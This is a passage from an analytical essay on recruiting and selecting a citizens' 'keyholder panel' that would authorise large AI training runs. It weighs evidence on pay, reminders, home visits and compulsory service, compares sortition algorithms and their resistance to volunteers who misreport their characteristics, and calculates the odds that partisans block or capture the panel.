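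Two other studies found that visits changed who took part. Before the French elections of 2012, Braconnier, Dormagen and Pons (2013) randomly assigned 4,118 buildings, housing 38,000 citizens, to a control group or one of six kinds of doorstep visit. Some visitors only encouraged people to register to vote, while others offered to register them on the spot, which saved them a trip to the town hall. The visits raised new registrations by 30 per cent and brought in people with different social backgrounds and political preferences. In Britain, interviewers for a national readership survey visited households that had ignored an invitation and two reminders. *Effectiveness of the knock-to-nudge approach for establishing contact with the respondents* (2025) found that the visits raised the response rate, improved the make-up of the sample and brought in more people who read no newspapers or magazines.

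That last result is encouraging, because non-readers presumably have little interest in a survey about reading, and a keyholder panel needs people with little prior interest in AI. But the interviewers also made the task easier by offering to go through the questions in person. The four sets of visits suggest that a visit changes the make-up of the pool when it removes an obstacle, such as a language barrier or a trip across town, and otherwise finds more of the people who were already likely to accept. A visitor can correct a mistaken belief that a keyholder needs technical knowledge, but can't shorten the term.

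The closest test for an assembly was in Southampton in 2023. In *Get out to Deliberate*, Tabero, Khoban and colleagues describe how nine canvassers tried to reach 1,224 randomly clustered households in the ten days before registration closed. The abstract gives the design but no results. Participedia's *Southampton Citizens Climate Assembly* (2025) records 201 volunteers from 8,000 invitations, or 2.5 per cent, although members received £340 and help with travel and childcare costs. Canvassing about 15 per cent of the invited households therefore did not lift the acceptance rate above the usual range.

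German organisers have developed visits into a distinct method, the outreach lottery. Hallo Bundestag's *Embedding Constituency Days in Politics* describes using it to recruit people who would not otherwise take part for one-day meetings where about 25 people meet members of parliament. A recruiter interviewed in Mehr Demokratie's *Exactly you are important* calls the work a tightrope walk between finding out why someone is reluctant and pushing them. He advises carrying a fresh copy of the invitation, since most people no longer have theirs.

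Recruiters for a keyholder panel should put even less pressure on people, because the post may be dangerous and someone who agrees on the doorstep just to end the conversation will probably withdraw later. They should also visit only people on a fixed list, to prevent a repeat of the Irish lapse, and visit each person twice, as Mexico's recruiters do.

### Pay and job protection

The strongest evidence on pay comes from Austria's Good Council for Redistribution, in which 50 residents decided in 2024 how to distribute €25 million of the heiress Marlene Engelhorn's inheritance. Members received €1,200 for each of six weekends, while Austria's national climate assembly had paid €100 a weekend. *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) reports that 1,424 of the 10,000 people invited registered, or 14.2 per cent, compared with the roughly 5 per cent that organisers had expected based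 on earlier assemblies.

Besides pay, the council's attractions included worldwide press coverage and €25 million for its members to hand out. These make the council closer to a keyholder panel than an advisory assembly is, but they also make it impossible to say how much of the increase was due to pay.

Registrants were still disproportionately well educated. Graduates' share of the registrants was 2.3 times their share of the population, and people with only compulsory schooling had 0.38 times theirs. Applied to the overall rate, these ratios imply that about 32 per cent of graduates registered and about 5 per cent of the least educated. Even 5 per cent would be a welcome overall rate for many assemblies. In the German assembly on nutrition, according to the *FAQ* of the country's main website on citizens' assemblies, graduates made up 71.5 per cent of applicants and 26.3 per cent of the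 population. They were about seven times as likely as other people to apply, compared with about three times in Austria. Higher pay may explain part of that difference, but the two countries count graduates differently and the assemblies covered different topics.

Opinion on the council's subject also affected who registered. People who thought Austria's distribution of wealth unfair were about twice as likely to register as people who thought it fair. But nearly 8 per cent of those who thought it fair registered, a far higher rate than among people unconcerned about climate change who received letters from Climate Assembly UK.

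Haselmayer also asked 302 of the registrants about their motives. Money mattered most to the unemployed, to people with less interest in politics and to those who knew less about the subject. These are the people a keyholder panel lacks. Partisans who would serve unpaid have little reason to respond to pay, so offering it should mostly bring in other people.

Paying more does not always produce a more balanced mix of participants. Witte et al. (2023) compared incentives for joining an online survey panel. Among payments made only after people took part, €20 raised participation most, but €10 did better on demographic balance. Predictions of how pay affects sign-ups are also unreliable. *Do participation rates vary with participation payments in laboratory experiments?* reports an experiment that offered 1,734 people random amounts between $5 and $15. The researchers expected sign-ups to rise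 from about 10 to 25 per cent across that range, but only 7.2 per cent of people signed up overall.

Rewards other than money look weaker. *How Not to Increase Participation in Local Government* describes a randomised survey experiment about serving on local committees. Promising social recognition had no effect, and offering skills training made people less willing to serve. Keyholders would need training, but the letter should not present it as a benefit.

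Haselmayer thinks that public authorities would struggle to justify the Good Council's rates. They would be easier to justify for a keyholder panel, because its members would work for years and poorly paid members would be cheaper to bribe. Paying 21 members €1,200 each for one weekend a month would cost about €300,000 a year, very little compared with the cost of the computations they would control.

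None of these experiments varied job protection. A law that made employers release keyholders and forbade dismissing them would help employees who feared for their jobs, but not the self-employed people in Jacquet's interviews who put their work first. They would need compensation for lost business.

### A compulsory information session

Most people who receive a letter never reply, and many of them have probably not considered the offer. A reader responding to an essay by Pope proposed requiring everyone in the initial sample to attend a meeting about what the assembly would do, after which they could freely decide whether to volunteer. The reader presumed that this would raise acceptance but had no evidence.

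At British Columbia's meetings, 95 per cent of those who came stayed in the draw. This is an upper limit on acceptance, because all of them had already replied to a letter. People who came only because the law required it would accept much less often. Halle may be a more realistic guide. Recruiters there who found someone at home succeeded 19 per cent of the time, though they were recruiting for a single medical examination.

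An information session before the draw would most help people who doubt their own competence, because they could work through a sample request and see whether they understood it. It would do little for a parent with no free weekends. It would attract few extra partisans, since most people who want a key would have answered the letter anyway. The main risk is that a ministry or an AI company running the session could describe the job in a way that discouraged sceptics, so an independent body should write the script and record who accepts after each session.

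### Compulsory service and its excuses

*Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) points out that American courts can compel people to serve on juries. Spanish electoral law similarly drafts polling-station officials by lot. Those drafted have seven days to submit a documented excuse, and absence without a good reason is an offence punishable by a fine or imprisonment.

Both systems have to excuse some people, and this brings back self-selection, because a carer or business owner with a valid excuse will use it only if they want to avoid service. At Michael Jackson's trial, a question about hardship could have removed almost half of the people summoned. A limited search found no recent national figures, for either American juries or Spanish polling stations, on how many people ignored a summons, were excused or served.

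A legal duty to serve protects the panel from partisans only if most people perform it. Suppose partisans are 3 per cent of the people summoned and all of them serve. If four in five of the others also serve, partisans make up 4 per cent of those available for the panel. If half do, the figure is 6 per cent. If only one in ten does, it is 24 per cent, the same as under a voluntary scheme with 4 per cent acceptance. In Turin, perhaps 6 to 9 per cent of those called were willing to sit, so partisans would have made up between a quarter and a third of those available if all of them had served.

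### The dispute over compulsion

Some supporters of compulsory service argue from civic duty. The Equality by Lot post *Mark Rice-Oxley* (2020) discusses a *Guardian* editor who came away from a citizens' assembly so hopeful that he suggested making a stint on one "mandatory, like jury service or driving tests". One reader objected that the proposal had nothing to do with representation, because the editor had thought the volunteers reflected their community well enough. Civic duty is a weak argument for compulsory service on a keyholder panel, because with 21 seats among 250 million adults, hardly anyone would have the experience.

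The argument that compulsory service guards against zealots is much stronger. If nobody could escape service, partisans would hold 3 per cent of the seats on average, and their chance of getting eight seats would fall from about 10 per cent to about 1 in 11 million. Compulsion does less to prevent leaks, because the panel would still have a 47 per cent chance of including at least one partisan.

Opponents of conscription say that unwilling members will be resentful or careless. A few bored members do limited harm in an assembly of 100, but a keyholder who ignores a request has in effect refused it. If all 21 members are honest and would approve a particular run, but each has a 90 per cent chance of answering in time, the request fails about once in 1,600 times. If conscripts answer in time only 70 per cent of the time, it fails 28 per cent of the time. Conscription is meant to keep out partisans,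 but it could block more good requests than they would have. A resentful member may also sell a key or leave it where someone can steal it. Deadlines of several weeks would reduce missed responses but not the risk of sale or theft.

The objection from liberty is also stronger here than for juries. A keyholder would be on call for years, while a juror usually serves for days or weeks. A criminal trial by jury needs jurors, but regulators or auditors could hold the keys instead of citizens. Voluntary assemblies take another approach, which one speaker in Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Debating Sortition* describes as removing barriers to taking part, for example with pay and childcare.

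Compelling people to serve is hardest to defend when the post is dangerous. A government that forced someone to hold a key would be responsible for whatever an attacker did to them or their family. If it excused people who were afraid, the panel would fill with people who were not, including those who wanted a key badly enough to accept the risk. If it refused to excuse them, the panel would include frightened members who might give in to the first threat. Supporters of compulsion have no good answer to this when the post carries a serious risk of violence, though they have a better case for compelling people to attend an afternoon's briefing.

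### Which measures to try first

A designer should first decide what share of the pool partisans can safely make up. At 10 per cent, their chance of getting at least eight of the 21 seats is about 1 in 1,600. To keep them to that share, at least 11 per cent of everyone else must accept if 40 per cent of partisans do, and at least 28 per cent if every partisan does.

| Everyone else's acceptance rate | What might produce it | Partisans' share if 40% of them accept | Partisans' share if all of them accept |
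|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | One ordinary letter | 24% | 44% |
| 7% | Two reminders, if they work as well as in Halle | 15% | 31% |
| 14% | High pay, real power and publicity, as at the Good Council | 8% | 18% |
| 20% | Compulsory information session, **assumed** | 6% | 13% |
| 80% | Compulsory service with few excuses, **assumed** | – | 4% |

The organisers should start with both good pay and two reminders. Keyholders deserve the pay anyway, and reminders cost little. The organisers should withhold the reminders from a random fraction of the people invited, to learn whether reminders change the mix of volunteers as well as their number. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* used random variation of this kind to correct for differences between people who answered and people who did not.

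To estimate how many volunteers have fixed views, the organisers could ask them anonymously whether any evidence would change their minds about large training runs, and promise that the answers would not affect selection. If people who accept after a reminder have fixed views as often as those who accept at once, the reminders have enlarged the pool without making it more open-minded. Organisers should also check in rehearsals whether late volunteers answer requests on time, since people who needed three letters before accepting may also respond slowly as keyholders.

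If acceptance is still below the target, the organisers should next try home visits, starting with a random sample of those who have not replied. They should extend the visits only if these bring in people whom the letters missed. A compulsory information session is justified if the pool still falls short and follow-up interviews show that most people ignored the offer without considering it. If most understood the offer and refused, a session would waste their time.

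Compulsory service should require much stronger evidence. The organisers would need to show that the danger was low, that excuses would remove only a small minority, and that conscripts in a trial with dummy keys answered at least nine requests in ten. If they cannot show all three, they should keep service voluntary and change the number of seats or the threshold.

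## Drawing the panel under quotas when volunteers can lie

Good pay and reminders can make the pool of volunteers less skewed, but some groups will still accept more often than others, so the draw itself needs quotas to correct the remaining skew. Quotas do nothing directly about members with a fixed aim, and they give volunteers a reason to lie, because claiming to belong to a group short of volunteers improves the chance of a seat.

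### What quotas repair

If the pool for the 21-seat keyholder panel were as skewed towards graduates as the pool for the German assembly on nutrition, a random draw would give graduates 15 seats on average. A quota of five or six seats would match their share of the population.

A quota sets how many people come from a category, but not which ones. The non-graduates who fill the other 15 or 16 seats all volunteered, and they may be more interested in politics, or surer of their own influence, than the non-graduates who threw the letter away. Quotas on single characteristics also leave combinations uncontrolled, so a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of people under 30 but no women under 30.

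Quotas can even increase the number of committed partisans on the panel. Suppose the population is split equally between two groups, and ordinary members accept 6 per cent of invitations in the first and 2 per cent in the second. Partisans are 3 per cent of each group, and 40 per cent of them accept. From 20,000 invitations, the first group supplies 582 ordinary volunteers and 120 partisans, while the second supplies 194 ordinary volunteers and 120 partisans. Partisans therefore make up 17 per cent of the volunteers in the first group and 38 per cent in the second.

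A random draw from the whole pool would give partisans 5 of the 21 seats on average. A quota that splits the seats evenly between the groups would give them 5.8, because it moves seats to the group in which fewer ordinary people volunteered. The difference disappears if partisans in that group, like its ordinary members, are only a third as likely to accept as their counterparts in the other group. Organisers still have good reasons to match the panel to the census, even though doing so may add partisans, since a panel of graduates would have its own blind spots.

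### Weighting volunteers by their chance of accepting

A method that Flanigan and colleagues published in 2020 tries to correct for self-selection by adjusting each volunteer's chance of being drawn from the pool. That chance is proportional to 1/*q*, where *q* is the estimated probability that an invited person with the volunteer's characteristics accepts. Suppose one volunteer belongs to a group in which 2 per cent of invited people accept, and another to a group in which 8 per cent do. The method makes the first volunteer four times as likely to be drawn as the second. People in the first group are a quarter as likely to enter the pool, so people in both groups have the same overall chance of reaching the panel.

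Flanigan and colleagues took *q* from their model of who volunteered for Climate Assembly UK, which they fitted with the help of a general survey. The lowest *q* they estimated for anyone in the pool was 0.78 per cent. They simulated many pools from a population of 60 million and found that everyone had a nearly equal overall chance of a seat. The Sortition Foundation's procedure at the time, which searched for a panel that met the quotas without controlling individual chances, gave some people less than half an equal chance and others 1.3 times an equal chance.

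The simulated people accepted exactly as the model predicted, so the simulation tested the draw but not the model's assumptions. The model assumes that acceptance depends only on recorded characteristics, that each characteristic affects it independently of the others, and that the survey mirrors the population.

Partisans violate the first assumption. If a partisan's age, education and region suggest an acceptance rate of 4 per cent, but they belong to a group that accepts at 40 per cent, they have ten times the chance of a seat that they would have if everyone's chance were equal. The weighting therefore does not reduce the partisans' advantage. If their characteristics suggest a rate of 1 per cent, they have forty times an equal chance, because the method gives more weight to people with low estimated acceptance rates.

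Weighting also meets quotas only approximately. The method guarantees that no category will miss its target by more seats than there are characteristics in use. For Climate Assembly UK, the draws came within five seats of exact proportionality. An error of five seats is tolerable on a panel of 110 but not on a panel of 21.

### Why a false answer pays

Quotas and weights both depend on what volunteers report about themselves. In *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (2024), Flanigan, Liang and colleagues used a small example to show how much a volunteer can gain from a false answer.

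The organisers of a climate panel want ten members. In the population, 20 per cent are less concerned about climate change and 80 per cent are more concerned, so the organisers reserve two seats for the first group and eight for the second. They invite 1,000 households, and 100 people volunteer, of whom 4 are truly less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who answers honestly competes with 95 others for eight seats and has an 8 per cent chance. If the same person claims to be less concerned, they compete with four others for two seats and have a 40 per cent chance.

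The lie also lowers the chance of a seat from 50 to 40 per cent for each of the four sincere members of the smaller group, and the more concerned majority gains an average of 0.4 of a seat from the minority.

The proportions come from a real selection task, which the paper identifies only by a code. Its 1,727 volunteers and 110 seats match those of Climate Assembly UK. If it was that assembly, only four volunteers were "not at all concerned", too few to fill that group's proportional share of the seats. If the organisers had insisted on six such members, up to two people could have guaranteed themselves seats by falsely claiming to be unconcerned.

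No selection algorithm can remove the incentive to lie without giving up the quotas. Under a proportional quota, a group's seats depend on its share of the population, but its number of volunteers also depends on how often its members accept the invitation. Each volunteer's chance is the group's seats divided by its volunteers, so it is higher in groups that accept less often. In a pool like the German one, a graduate who passed as a non-graduate would be about seven times as likely to get a seat.

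Some volunteers lie. In *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, Baharav and Flanigan (2024) report anecdotes from practitioners that people tend to falsely claim membership of marginalised groups, especially when the claim is hard to check or challenge. These people appear to act alone. Nobody has measured how common this is, and the anecdotes come from assemblies where a seat brought much less power than a key would.

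### How different algorithms treat the same liar

In the climate example the choice of algorithm makes no difference, because with one characteristic and exact quotas, any method that treats members of the same group equally must give the liar a 40 per cent chance. With several characteristics, many sets of chances can satisfy the quotas, and algorithms differ in which set they produce.

Flanigan and colleagues use a carefully constructed pool to show how much can depend on this. The following version puts numbers to it. A panel of 20 must be half graduates and half non-graduates, and also half city residents and half country residents. The pool has 800 people:

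- 440 graduates from the city
- 180 non-graduates from the city
- 180 graduates from the country
- no non-graduates from the country

Every city graduate on the panel would have to be balanced by a non-graduate from the country. Since there are none, no city graduate can be selected. If one city graduate falsely claims to be a non-graduate from the country, a panel can include one honest city graduate, but only if it also includes the liar. The 439 honest city graduates share that one seat, so the liar's chance of selection must be 439 times as high as each of theirs.

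| Algorithm | What it optimises | Liar's chance with 800 volunteers | Liar's chance with 8,000 volunteers | Each honest city graduate's chance with 800 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | Raises the lowest chance as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on | 100% | 100% | 0.23% |
| Nash welfare | Makes the product of everyone's chances as large as possible | 100% | 100% | 0.23% |
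| Maximum entropy | Makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely | 60% | 12% | 0.14% |
| Goldilocks | Balances the highest chance against the lowest | 52% | 17% | 0.12% |
| Minimax | Makes the highest chance as low as possible | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

The larger pool in the table has the same proportions and still only one liar. Leximin, which is widely used for real assemblies, puts the liar on every panel because that is the only way to raise the honest city graduates' tiny chances. Nash welfare has the same result. Neither effectively limits how high one person's chance can go.

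Minimax does set such a limit, and it protects best against the liar, but it leaves each honest city graduate with only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of a seat. Flanigan and colleagues studied it as one of a family of measures called norms, which raise the gap between each volunteer's chance and the average to a power *p* and add up the results. With *p* = 2, the algorithm penalises large gaps more than small ones. As *p* grows, the largest gap counts for more until it alone matters, which in practice is minimax.

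Baharav and Flanigan designed the Goldilocks algorithm as a compromise. It minimises the sum of two ratios: the highest chance of selection among the volunteers divided by the average, and the average divided by the lowest. The first ratio is large if any volunteer's chance is very high, and the second is large if any volunteer's chance is very low, so the algorithm avoids both.

Maximum entropy, which de Azevedo and Gölz developed in 2026, is designed for randomness instead of equality. It is equivalent to drawing 21 volunteers at random and redrawing until they meet the quotas, but the actual algorithm is much faster. The liar does fairly well in the smaller pool because one false answer makes many new panels possible. In the larger pool, those panels are a much smaller fraction of the total.

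Several liars can exploit Leximin together. If city graduates make up 95 per cent of a pool, the right false answers can guarantee seats for nine of them on a panel of 20. In the worked example, eight members are enough to block a request. A real pool would rarely suit the liars so well, and they would need to know what everyone else had reported.

### What a larger pool does

If ten times as many people volunteered in the climate example, the less concerned group would have 40 sincere members instead of 4. A lone liar's chance of selection would then fall from 40 per cent to 5 per cent. That chance is small, though still about six times the 0.8 per cent the person would have by answering honestly.

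Flanigan and colleagues proved that a larger pool similarly lowers the limit on what a liar can gain under the norms, even with many characteristics. Under minimax, doubling the pool halves that limit, and no algorithm of the kind they studied can lower it faster. With *p* = 2, the pool must be four times as large to halve the limit. A larger pool guarantees no such protection under leximin or Nash welfare, because there are pools of any size in which one false answer raises a person's chance of selection from zero to certainty.

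Goldilocks falls between the two. Baharav and Flanigan show that it limits a liar's gain to an amount proportional to (√*c*)/*n*, where *c* is the number of liars and *n* the size of the pool. Under Leximin the gain can be as large as *c*/*n*. If 1 per cent of the pool lies whatever its size, making the pool ten times as large reduces the Goldilocks limit by about two-thirds but leaves the Leximin figure unchanged.

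All these results describe trends rather than the actual gain in a pool of a particular size, and they need conditions that real pools often fail to meet. The Goldilocks result requires every combination of characteristics in the pool to be shared by more people than there are seats on the panel. In the eight real pools in the 2024 paper by Flanigan and colleagues, fewer than four people on average shared each combination, while the panels had between 20 and 110 seats. One pool had 239 volunteers and 202 different combinations. The result for norms requires only some combinations to be common, as long as people with those combinations could fill a valid panel.

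The norm results also cover a simplified problem in which the panel must meet its targets only on average. De Azevedo and Gölz extend the analysis to quotas that every panel must meet and prove that maximum entropy then limits manipulation as well as any algorithm can. They use equivalent assumptions about the pool, so the same doubts apply. They also warn that their result is hard to compare with the one for Goldilocks, which rests on stronger assumptions.

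A larger pool helps only if the number of liars does not grow with it. In the climate example, ten liars in a pool of 1,000 would each have a 4 per cent chance of a seat, so together they would take 0.4 of a seat on average, the same as one liar in a pool of 100. A foreign government with three agents in the pool would lose influence as the pool grew, but partisans would keep theirs if the organisers enlarged the pool by sending more letters, because their share of it would stay the same.

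### Findings from real assembly data

Both 2024 papers tested the algorithms on records from real assemblies. Flanigan and colleagues simulated larger pools by copying each of their eight pools several times, and tried three ways of lying. In the simplest, a volunteer claims the most underrepresented answer to every question, which takes no knowledge of the algorithm. Under Leximin and Nash welfare, a person who lied about only one characteristic could still gain a great deal in larger pools, while under the norms the gain fell quickly as the pool grew. Flanigan and colleagues conclude that even doubling the usual size of a pool would make a substantial difference.

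Copying a pool probably makes this look easier than it is. It gives every volunteer a duplicate, so no quota depends on a single person any longer. But new volunteers would bring new rare combinations. In two of the eight pools, the simplest lie reduced the chances of nearly everyone who might have tried it.

Baharav and Flanigan compared the algorithms on nine pools. For each algorithm, the table shows the lowest and highest chance of selection that any volunteer had. The lowest is given as a share of the highest minimum that any algorithm could achieve, and the highest as a multiple of the smallest achievable maximum.

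| Algorithm | Lowest chance, compared with the best possible | Highest chance, compared with the smallest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 98% to 100% | 1 to 3.5 times |
| Nash welfare | 45% to 90% | 1 to 3.5 times |
| Goldilocks | 70% to 100% | 1 to 1.4 times |
| Minimax | 0% to 25% | 1 time |

Goldilocks came within 10 per cent of the best possible result on both measures in seven of the nine pools. Minimax gave at least one volunteer no chance of being selected in eight of the nine, and Flanigan and colleagues found the same in all eight of their pools. An algorithm of this kind minimises only the highest chance of selection, so it can leave some volunteers with none.

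In an ordinary assembly, this is unfair to the volunteers who never had a real chance of being drawn. On a keyholder panel it is also a security problem, because an attacker who can work out who those volunteers are has fewer people to bribe or threaten before the draw.

In four of the nine pools, the quotas alone forced at least one volunteer onto every possible panel, whichever algorithm the organisers used. De Azevedo and Gölz found the same pattern when they compared Leximin, Goldilocks, maximum entropy and an older heuristic on 47 real pools. They took the highest chance of selection that any volunteer had in each pool, and the median was 100 per cent for every algorithm. So in about half the pools or more, at least one volunteer was certain or almost certain of a seat. The quotas are responsible for these guaranteed seats, which are far more valuable to an attacker than a slightly better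 chance.

Maximum entropy is less fair to individual volunteers, but it can draw a wider variety of panels. Across the 47 pools, the volunteer least likely to be selected had an average chance of 3.4 per cent, compared with 8 per cent under Leximin and 7.7 per cent under Goldilocks. The standard versions of Leximin and Goldilocks spread their probability over a small number of panels, so some volunteers are much more likely than others to be selected together. If several partisans appeared together on those few panels, a blocking group could be more likely than you would expect from their individual chances.

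De Azevedo and Gölz also tested how well the algorithms represent characteristics that have no quota. They removed one quota at a time, such as age, and counted how often the resulting panels met it anyway. Maximum entropy generally did better, and in many cases the standard versions of the other algorithms could never have produced a panel that met the removed quota. Maximum entropy therefore helps with traits that organisers forgot to measure, but it offers little protection against partisans. If partisans make up 24 per cent of the pool and resemble other volunteers in their recorded characteristics, they will hold about 24 per cent of the seats under any of these algorithms.

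### Choosing the characteristics

The organisers of a keyholder panel should base most quotas on facts they can check. If they draw invitations from a population register, they know each person's age and address, and often their sex, before anyone replies. If they write to households instead, they can confirm the same facts with an identity document and proof of address.

Education is harder to check. A certificate can prove that someone has a degree, but almost nothing can prove that someone lacks one, and volunteers who lie usually gain by claiming less education than they have. Leaving education out of the quotas could give graduates 15 of the 21 seats if the pool resembled the German one. A cautious compromise would be to keep a loose quota with two broad levels, compare the answers with public professional records, and tell volunteers that they will lose their place if they give a false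 answer.

Quotas for opinions about AI would be much more dangerous. Organisers may be tempted to use them because census-based quotas cannot balance a pool full of people who want every training run stopped. Suppose a third of adults think that most frontier training runs should go ahead, and the organisers reserve seven of the 21 seats for them. Of the 1,016 volunteers in the pool, only 50 hold this view, while 240 are partisans who want every run refused.

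| How the partisans answer | Partisans' average number of seats out of 21 |
|---|---|
| There is no opinion quota | 5.0 |
| All answer honestly | 3.5 |
| 16 of the 240 claim to favour training runs | 5.0 |
| 120 of the 240 claim to favour training runs | 6.9 |

The quota works well if everyone is honest. If only one partisan in fifteen lies, its benefit is gone, and if half of them lie, the panel is worse than it would be without the quota. People who want a key badly enough to serve for years would presumably give a false answer to get one. An anonymous survey doesn't carry this risk if its answers affect nobody's chance of selection.

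They should also use few characteristics. Four age bands, two sexes and four regions make 32 combinations, so a pool of 800 has an average of 25 people in each, just above the panel's 21 seats. Even if the volunteers were spread evenly, the Goldilocks guarantee would cover at most four liars. Adding three levels of education would make 96 combinations with about eight people in each, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Flanigan and colleagues found that removing the most skewed characteristics also reduced the gain from lying under most algorithms, though Leximin remained vulnerable until hardly any skew was left.

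With quotas this simple, maximum entropy is probably the best choice for a keyholder panel. De Azevedo and Gölz tried it on 86 real pools, and it failed to produce a panel for only eight, each of which had at least eight characteristics. Goldilocks would be a reasonable alternative if fairness to each volunteer mattered more. With either algorithm, the organisers should calculate everyone's chance before the draw. The average would be about 2.6 per cent in a pool of 800. If anyone's chance exceeded, say, 10 per cent, they should loosen the quota responsible or recruit more people from the scarce group.

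### Publishing the draw

A public draw prevents cheating by the organisers, who could otherwise choose the members themselves and pretend to hold a lottery. When using Leximin, organisers publish an anonymised list of 1,000 possible panels, numbered from 000 to 999, then draw three digits in public with a lottery machine. Volunteers who know their own code can work out their chance of selection by counting the panels they are on. Someone who appears on 26 of the 1,000 has a 2.6 per cent chance.

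Baharav and Flanigan found that turning the Goldilocks results into a list of 1,000 panels barely changed the highest and lowest chances of selection. With maximum entropy, the organisers would have to fill the list with panels drawn at random, so the number of panels each volunteer appears on would vary by luck. A volunteer with a 2.6 per cent chance would typically appear on between 21 and 31 of 1,000 panels, or between 247 and 279 of 10,000. Drawing from the longer list takes only one more digit and makes it much easier to see that nobody has been favoured.

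The independent body that holds a copy of the invitation list should finish checking the volunteers and their details before the organisers generate the panels, because a fair draw from a published list is no evidence that the people on it told the truth or that the list came from an honest pool. The organisers should also deposit the quotas with that body before sending any invitations, but publish them only after volunteering has closed. This would prevent the organisers from changing the quotas to suit particular volunteers. It would also make it slightly harder for volunteers to tailor their answers, though anyone can still look up who tends to be missing from citizens' assemblies and guess which answers will help.

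## Choosing the number of seats, the threshold and the pool size

Quotas and algorithms cannot remove committed partisans from a pool, so the panel must be able to tolerate a few. How many it can tolerate depends on the number of seats, the number of approvals required, and the number of volunteers in the draw. If hostile members act alone, standard sampling mathematics gives the chance of capture for any combination of the three.

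### The formula for capture

Suppose *M* people volunteer, *H* of them are hostile, and the organisers draw *n* members at random. If capture takes at least *k* hostile members, its probability is

P(at least *k* hostile) = the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of C(*H*, *i*) × C(*M* − *H*, *n* − *i*) / C(*M*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. The bottom of the fraction is the number of possible panels. The top is the number of panels with exactly *i* hostile members, which is the number of ways to choose those members multiplied by the number of ways to fill the remaining seats. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which applies whenever nobody can be drawn twice.

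Suppose ten people volunteer, two of them are hostile, and a panel of three drawn by lot decides by majority, so two hostile members can capture it. There are C(10, 3) = 120 possible panels. A captured panel must contain both hostile volunteers and one of the other eight, which gives 8 panels. The chance of capture is 8/120, or 6.7 per cent.

When the pool is much larger than the panel, taking one person out hardly changes the mix, and every seat has nearly the same chance *h* = *H*/*M* of going to someone hostile. The simpler binomial formula then works well:

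P(at least *k* hostile) ≈ the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) × *h*^*i* × (1 − *h*)^(*n* − *i*)

For three seats and *h* = 0.2, the binomial estimate is 3 × 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.008, or 10.4 per cent. This is a poor estimate for the pool of ten, because the panel takes nearly a third of the pool. For a pool of 1,000 with 200 hostile volunteers, the exact answer is also 10.4 per cent. In the worked example, with 240 partisans among 1,016 volunteers, the exact chance of at least eight partisans on a 21-seat panel is 9.8 per cent, and the binomial estimate is 10.0 per cent.

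The binomial formula is also exact, whatever the pool's size, if each member of the pool is hostile with the same probability, independently of the others. *IRS* (2023) makes this assumption about Algorand, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain jointly). It sets the probability below a third, and notes that more than a third of the members could still turn out to be hostile by chance. *Carnot* (2023), which describes a system for reaching agreement among many computers, shows that the hypergeometric formula applies when the number of hostile members in the pool is fixed.

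### When more seats help

A larger panel resembles its pool more closely. If a fifth of the pool is hostile, a hostile majority requires an unlucky draw, which becomes less likely as seats are added. If three-fifths is hostile, a hostile majority is the expected result, and a small panel is more likely to avoid it.

| Seats | Hostile majority | Chance if 20% of the pool is hostile | Chance if 60% is hostile | At least one hostile member if 20% is hostile |
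|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5.8% | 68% | 67% |
| 11 | 6 | 1.2% | 75% | 91% |
| 21 | 11 | 0.1% | 83% | 99% |

These figures assume a large pool. The last column gives the chance of a leak, which rises with every added seat, whatever share of the pool is hostile.

Engineers who draw committees of computers at random meet the same limit. *A p/2 Adversary Power Resistant Blockchain Sharding Approach* (2020) considers a network of 2,000 computers divided into random groups, where a group fails if more than half its members are hostile. The chance of failure is very high when half the network is hostile, so most such systems assume that at most a third of the network is hostile.

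When approval needs two-thirds of the panel, the limit on blocking is lower, because slightly more than a third of the seats is enough to block. The next table keeps the two-thirds rule and varies the number of seats, using the pools in which 4 per cent or 2 per cent of ordinary people accept.

| Seats | Approvals required | Seats that block | Chance of a block, 24% partisans | Chance of a block, 38% partisans |
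|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 14% | 47% |
| 21 | 14 | 8 | 9.8% | 59% |
| 99 | 66 | 34 | 0.7% | 84% |

A panel of 99 would nearly solve the blocking problem in the 24 per cent pool but make it considerably worse in the 38 per cent pool. Part of the rise in the last column comes from rounding, since four seats are 44 per cent of nine and 34 seats are only 34 per cent of 99. A designer who does not know whether partisans make up more or less than a third of the pool cannot tell whether adding seats under this rule will help. Recruiting more ordinary volunteers helps in both cases.

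### Moving the threshold

The threshold is easier to change than the number of seats. The table below gives exact figures for 21 seats and the three pools from the worked example. Partisans make up 4, 24 and 38 per cent of these pools, which correspond to ordinary acceptance rates of 30, 4 and 2 per cent. The table assumes that all the partisans want the same outcome and that no honest member votes with them.

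| Approvals required | Seats that block | Block, 4% pool | Block, 24% pool | Block, 38% pool | Authorise, 24% pool | Authorise, 38% pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 1 in 13 billion | 0.4% | 13% | 0.4% | 13% |
| 12 | 10 | 1 in 530 million | 1.3% | 25% | 0.09% | 5.8% |
| 13 | 9 | 1 in 25 million | 3.9% | 41% | 0.02% | 2.2% |
| 14 | 8 | 1 in 1.4 million | 9.8% | 59% | 1 in 36,000 | 0.7% |
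| 15 | 7 | 1 in 99,000 | 21% | 75% | 1 in 270,000 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 6 | 1 in 8,400 | 37% | 88% | 1 in 2.5 million | 0.04% |
| 17 | 5 | 0.1% | 58% | 95% | 1 in 30 million | 0.006% |

In the 4 per cent pool, partisans have less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of authorising a run at any of these thresholds.

With 14 approvals required, partisans have less than a 1 per cent chance of authorising a run by themselves in any of the three pools, but in two of them they have a serious chance of blocking one. Lowering the threshold to 12 cuts the chance of a block in the 24 per cent pool from 9.8 to 1.3 per cent, but raises the chance of a hostile authorisation from 1 in 36,000 to about 1 in 1,200. If partisans are as likely to favour runs as to oppose them, the lower threshold is better unless a wrongful authorisation is more than about 100 times as bad as a block, as it may well be when the lock exists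 to prevent catastrophes.

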